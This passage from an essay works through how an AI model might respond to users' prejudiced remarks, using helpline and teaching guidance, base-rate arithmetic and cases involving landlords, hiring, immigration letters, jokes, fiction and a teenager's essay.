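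*Everyday Antiracism in Action*, a study of more than 120 hours of South African radio call-in shows, suggests that a hesitant first response can help because it gives someone who has said something possibly racist an opportunity to withdraw it. If they do not withdraw it, later responses can become more direct. This supports beginning with a question when the assistant is unsure what the user meant.

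The later steps apply less well to an assistant. Helplines end calls partly to protect their staff and keep the line free for other callers. 988 Lifeline's *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* (2020), guidance for an American crisis line, is about callers who abuse or harass the service. A landlord who repeats a stereotype about a third party while asking for a letter is not abusing the assistant.

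Crisis counsellors also have to avoid driving callers away. *Dealing with callers' racialised talk in suicide preventive helplines* (Iversen, Flinkfeldt and Hamed) analyses 17 Swedish calls, from a collection of 458, in which callers used ideas about race to make sense of their own mental health difficulties. Some call-takers questioned what the caller had said. Others sympathised in a way that left it unclear whether they agreed with the racism or only that the caller's life was hard. Others supported the caller with the mental health problem while resisting the racist explanation of it. An assistant could use this last approach with the landlord by sympathising about the lost rent without mentioning nationality.

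Teachers often receive much stricter advice. *Basic Strategies*, from the American education project Learning for Justice, tells them to interrupt every prejudiced remark at once. Soñia Galaviz, a fifth-grade teacher in Idaho, stops a maths lesson to do so. But she can refer to two months of work on classroom culture, and the other pupils have heard the remark too. An assistant in a private chat has no such history with the user and no class to protect. The teacher's rule would make more sense in a group chat, where someone from the targeted group may be reading.

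This guidance rests mostly on professional experience. That experience is useful evidence of what practitioners find workable, but a counsellor may keep a client's trust without making the client any less prejudiced.

### The cost of misreading a message

A counsellor can hear a client's tone of voice and may know the client well, while an assistant may have only one typed sentence. In the earlier invented example, 50 out of 1,000 messages are prejudiced and the assistant catches 90% of them. Now suppose that every message mentions a social group and the assistant wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless ones.

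If the assistant challenges every message it flags, it will make 45 deserved challenges and about 47 undeserved ones, and miss five prejudiced messages. About half of its challenges would be wrong even though it judges each kind of message correctly at least 90% of the time, because harmless messages far outnumber prejudiced ones.

The balance depends on the base rate, the share of messages that are prejudiced. In the table, the base rate changes while the assistant's accuracy stays the same.

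| Prejudiced messages per 1,000 | Deserved challenges | Undeserved challenges | Share deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | about 47 | 49% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

An assistant that helps students with history homework will receive many messages about ethnic groups, but probably few prejudiced ones. An assistant that talks to people whose comments moderators have just removed will receive a higher proportion of prejudiced messages. The same wording can therefore justify more suspicion from the second assistant than from the first.

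Whether a challenge is worth the risk also depends on how much harm it does when it is undeserved. Suppose a deserved challenge does an amount of good G, an undeserved one does an amount of harm H, and the probability that the user really expressed a prejudice is q. The expected benefit is then qG and the expected harm is (1 − q)H, so the challenge does more good than harm on average only if q is greater than H/(G + H).

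If an undeserved reproach does three times as much harm as a deserved one does good, the assistant should be more than 75% sure that a message is prejudiced before it reproaches the user. If an undeserved question does only a fifth as much harm as a deserved one does good, the threshold for asking is about 17%. When 50 messages in 1,000 are prejudiced, a flagged message has a 49% chance of being prejudiced, which is enough to justify a question but not a reproach. When only 10 in 1,000 are prejudiced, the chance is 15%, and even a question does slightly more harm than good on average.

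These ratios are guesses, but a reproach hurts a user who meant no harm more than a question or a relevant statistic does. The research on style offers no evidence that reproach works better than explanation.

If a landlord is about to turn a family away, a deserved challenge could do much more good, so the assistant should be willing to act on weaker evidence. But mistaken challenges may fall most heavily on the targets of prejudice, if the assistant challenges people who are only quoting an insult aimed at them.

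### The tenancy letter and the job applicants

The landlord's claim about tenants of one nationality is false, but the landlord has not asked whether it is true, and a reminder about one tenant's late rent does not depend on it. The assistant might write, "Here is a friendly reminder based on this tenant's payment record. I left nationality out of it."

This tells the landlord what the assistant has done without accusing anyone. It is also easy to overlook, and a critic could reasonably call it timid, because the landlord has power over people's homes, will probably choose another tenant one day, and could read the payment figures in a few seconds. A developer who gave more weight to that future applicant would have the assistant add the figures, if it had reliable ones. The six questions do not rule this out, and the case is close. It is no longer close if the landlord mentions that an applicant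 from the same country is coming tomorrow. The assistant should then say that most tenants from there pay on time and suggest checking the applicant's references.

The second case involves a manager who pastes in a list of job applicants and writes, "Take out the women who are likely to have kids soon." The request is clear, and the assistant can't carry it out without acting on the prejudice. If it did, particular women could lose the chance of a job within days. The assistant should refuse that part and explain why: "I can't remove women from the list on the grounds that they might have children. That's sex discrimination, which is illegal in many countries. I can compare everyone on experience, or help you plan cover for parental leave."

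The manager's generalisation may be accurate and still lead to discrimination. Women of that age may well be more likely than other applicants to take a long leave, which can be expensive for a firm of six people. But the manager would be holding that prediction against each woman, including those who will never have children.

A harder objection is that refusing may protect nobody. The manager can cross out the names in a minute without help, and may learn only to keep the reason quiet next time. That is possible, which makes the offer to plan for leave important, because it addresses the manager's actual worry. But the assistant would still be responsible for its part in drawing up the list even if the manager could do it alone, just as a colleague would be.

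### A question about race and a letter about immigration

A user who asks, "Is one race less intelligent than the others?" has invited an answer, so giving one is not an interruption. The assistant cannot tell why they are asking. They may be a student, or have just heard the claim at work, or believe it, and a reproach would be a poor reply in any of these cases.

A good answer might be, "No. Average test scores differ between some groups in some countries, but there's no good evidence that genetic differences between races explain this. Schooling, health and poverty all affect scores, and a group average tells you very little about any one person."

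Some critics of this answer would prefer the assistant not to mention the test scores, because a reader might remember the gap and forget the explanation. Hida and colleagues told their automated judge to count a reply as biased if its explanations or examples make a biased opinion seem more credible, even if the reply doesn't endorse that opinion. An answer that gave the gap without explaining it could fail that test. But if the assistant left the gap out, a user who already knew about the scores would conclude that it was hiding something.

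The more serious criticism is that "no" sounds too certain when some researchers still argue for a genetic contribution. The assistant can respond by describing the evidence and its limits if the user wants more detail. It should not present the question as evenly balanced just because people disagree.

Another user writes, "I want immigration cut by half. Help me write to my MP." This aim can pass McConnell and colleagues' test of reasonableness, because someone can want fewer immigrants while regarding them as equals. The assistant should write a good letter and keep its own opinion out of it.

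If the user's draft also says that most immigrants are criminals, the assistant should correct it as it would any other factual error: "I've focused the letter on housing. I took out the line saying that most immigrants are criminals, because it isn't true." The correction is relevant to the task, since the letter would spread the claim, and the claim could lead an MP to dismiss the whole argument.

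A woman waiting for a visa to join her husband might object that the assistant has treated her life as a topic for polite disagreement. If the policy passes, it will harm her and barely affect the user, however polite the discussion was. This is the best argument against leaving contested values unchallenged. Still, citizens are entitled to argue about immigration policy, and the assistant would help her husband write a letter opposing the policy just as well. The assistant can honestly give that defense only if it checks the husband's facts as strictly as the user's.

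### Anger, jokes and fiction

An hour after two men beat him up, a user writes about their ethnic group, "I hate those people, every one of them." The statement is prejudiced, but he may be injured, frightened or still in danger. The assistant should deal with that first: "I'm so sorry. Are you safe now, and are you hurt? The men who attacked you had no right to do that."

Guidance for crisis work supports this order. *Responding to Angry Expressions During Crisis Conversations* (2023), written for crisis counsellors, describes anger as a common way to cope with fear and sadness and recommends validating the person's emotions. The psychologist Samuel Knapp would probably ignore a slur from a patient who disclosed suicidal intent, and might wait to discuss one from a patient reacting to an upsetting event. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026), a study of AI moral assistants with 360 participants,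 recommends that an assistant immediately stop questioning a user's beliefs when it detects a risk to the user's safety.

Knapp can return to the subject at another session, but an assistant may never hear from the user again. If it says nothing about the group, it may miss its chance to respond while anger at two men is turning into a lasting belief about thousands of people. The sample reply reduces this risk slightly by blaming "the men who attacked you", which supports him without accepting the generalisation. If he asks the assistant to agree that the whole group is violent, it should gently decline. If he starts to plan revenge, the safety of other people becomes urgent too.

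An assistant has even less reason to challenge jokes about a user's own group. Suppose a user writes, "We're Greek, so the wedding will start when it starts. Give me some jokes about that for my speech." The assistant might just write the jokes. The user is teasing their own family and the guests will probably enjoy it, so a comment about stereotypes would be out of place.

Learning for Justice's *Speak Up* is stricter about schools, telling people to speak up against biased jokes as well as serious remarks. A classroom joke can humiliate a pupil who has to sit through it, whereas the wedding speech is unlikely to humiliate anyone. But the assistant cannot check that the user is Greek, and people sometimes claim to belong to a group in order to insult it. The assistant can instead consider whether the joke would be tolerable from an outsider. A joke about lateness probably would be, so the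 user's identity hardly matters. Jokes presenting the group as vermin would still be harmful once other people repeated them, even if the user were a member.

In fiction, what a user writes is separate from what they believe. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a landlady in 1950s London turns away a Jamaican couple. The assistant might introduce it with, "In this version, she tells them the room has gone while the card is still in the window." The landlady should be convincing, and the scene needs no warning that discrimination is wrong. A good writer may also have reasons to leave her unpunished at the end of the book.

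The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly overrides the usual guideline against swearing. A novelist who asks for a bigoted character has similarly asked for bigoted dialogue.

The comparison with swearing has a limit, because someone could use a fictional request to obtain propaganda and then post it without the story. The assistant can consider what the scene requires, which for the landlady is a few lines and two people to say them to. A request for five pages of her opinions on race, as persuasive as possible and with no one else in the room, is a request for propaganda. If the assistant is unsure, it can ask who is listening to her and what happens next, which a novelist should be able to answer. These questions will sometimes annoy a serious writer working on a long monologue, and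 some people with bad intentions will invent a plot to answer them.

### A teenager and a user who will not be persuaded

A 14-year-old who wants help with a geography essay on migration writes, "They're replacing us lol." The assistant can't tell whether the teenager believes this, is joking, or has copied it from a video. Learning for Justice's *Speak Up at School* (2022) notes that some prejudiced remarks come from ignorance while many others reflect hostility. Knapp thinks correction is most likely appropriate when a young person uses an offensive term, because they may not understand how it sounds, and recommends an educational or non-judgmental exchange.

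The assistant might write, "Where did you come across that? It's a slogan from a conspiracy theory that says someone is deliberately replacing white people with immigrants. There's no evidence of such a plan, so I wouldn't present it as a fact in your essay." The slogan is directly relevant to the homework, and explaining it gives the teenager a reason to drop it without calling them racist. The usual objection to paternalism is also weaker here because a child may not know enough to judge the slogan alone.

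Parents may still object that a company shouldn't shape their child's moral views. This is a good objection to a long lesson on racism, especially one they can't see, but a weaker one when the assistant corrects a false claim in an essay about migration, as a geography teacher would. The assistant may also be wrong about the user's age, but the reply would suit an adult who had picked up the slogan without knowing where it came from.

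The last case returns to the landlord. This time the assistant has added the payment figures, and the landlord answers, "I don't care what the figures say. I know what I've seen. Just change the date to Friday." The assistant could reply, "We see that differently. Here is the letter with Friday's date." It doesn't pretend to have changed its mind, but it also doesn't argue again, because that could seem condescending.

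*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-life AI use, gives another reason for restraint. It describes conversations in which an AI acted as a moral arbiter over matters such as spending and dating, in some cases for more than 200 exchanges. Users repeatedly asked for its approval and often adopted its judgements as their own standards without doing their own moral reasoning. Unlike the landlord, these users wanted guidance, so the study doesn't show that repeated correction would have this effect. But it does suggest that a user who finally gives in may not have been persuaded. Similarly, McConnell and colleagues expect moral changes that a psychiatric patient makes under pressure to last less well than changes based on reasons the patient accepts.

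In the experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, a whole conversation reduced belief much more than a bare statement did, so an assistant that stops after one correction may be giving up the method most likely to work. The assistant can let the landlord decide whether to continue by adding, "I'm happy to go through the figures if you ever want to." *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* recommends questioning a user's values when the user explicitly asks for it, and a landlord who accepts the offer has asked.

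The landlord's refusal to discuss the matter applies only to the remark. If the landlord returns a week later with three applications and asks the assistant to rank the applicant from that country last, the assistant should decline and offer to rank all three by income and references, even though this means raising the subject again.
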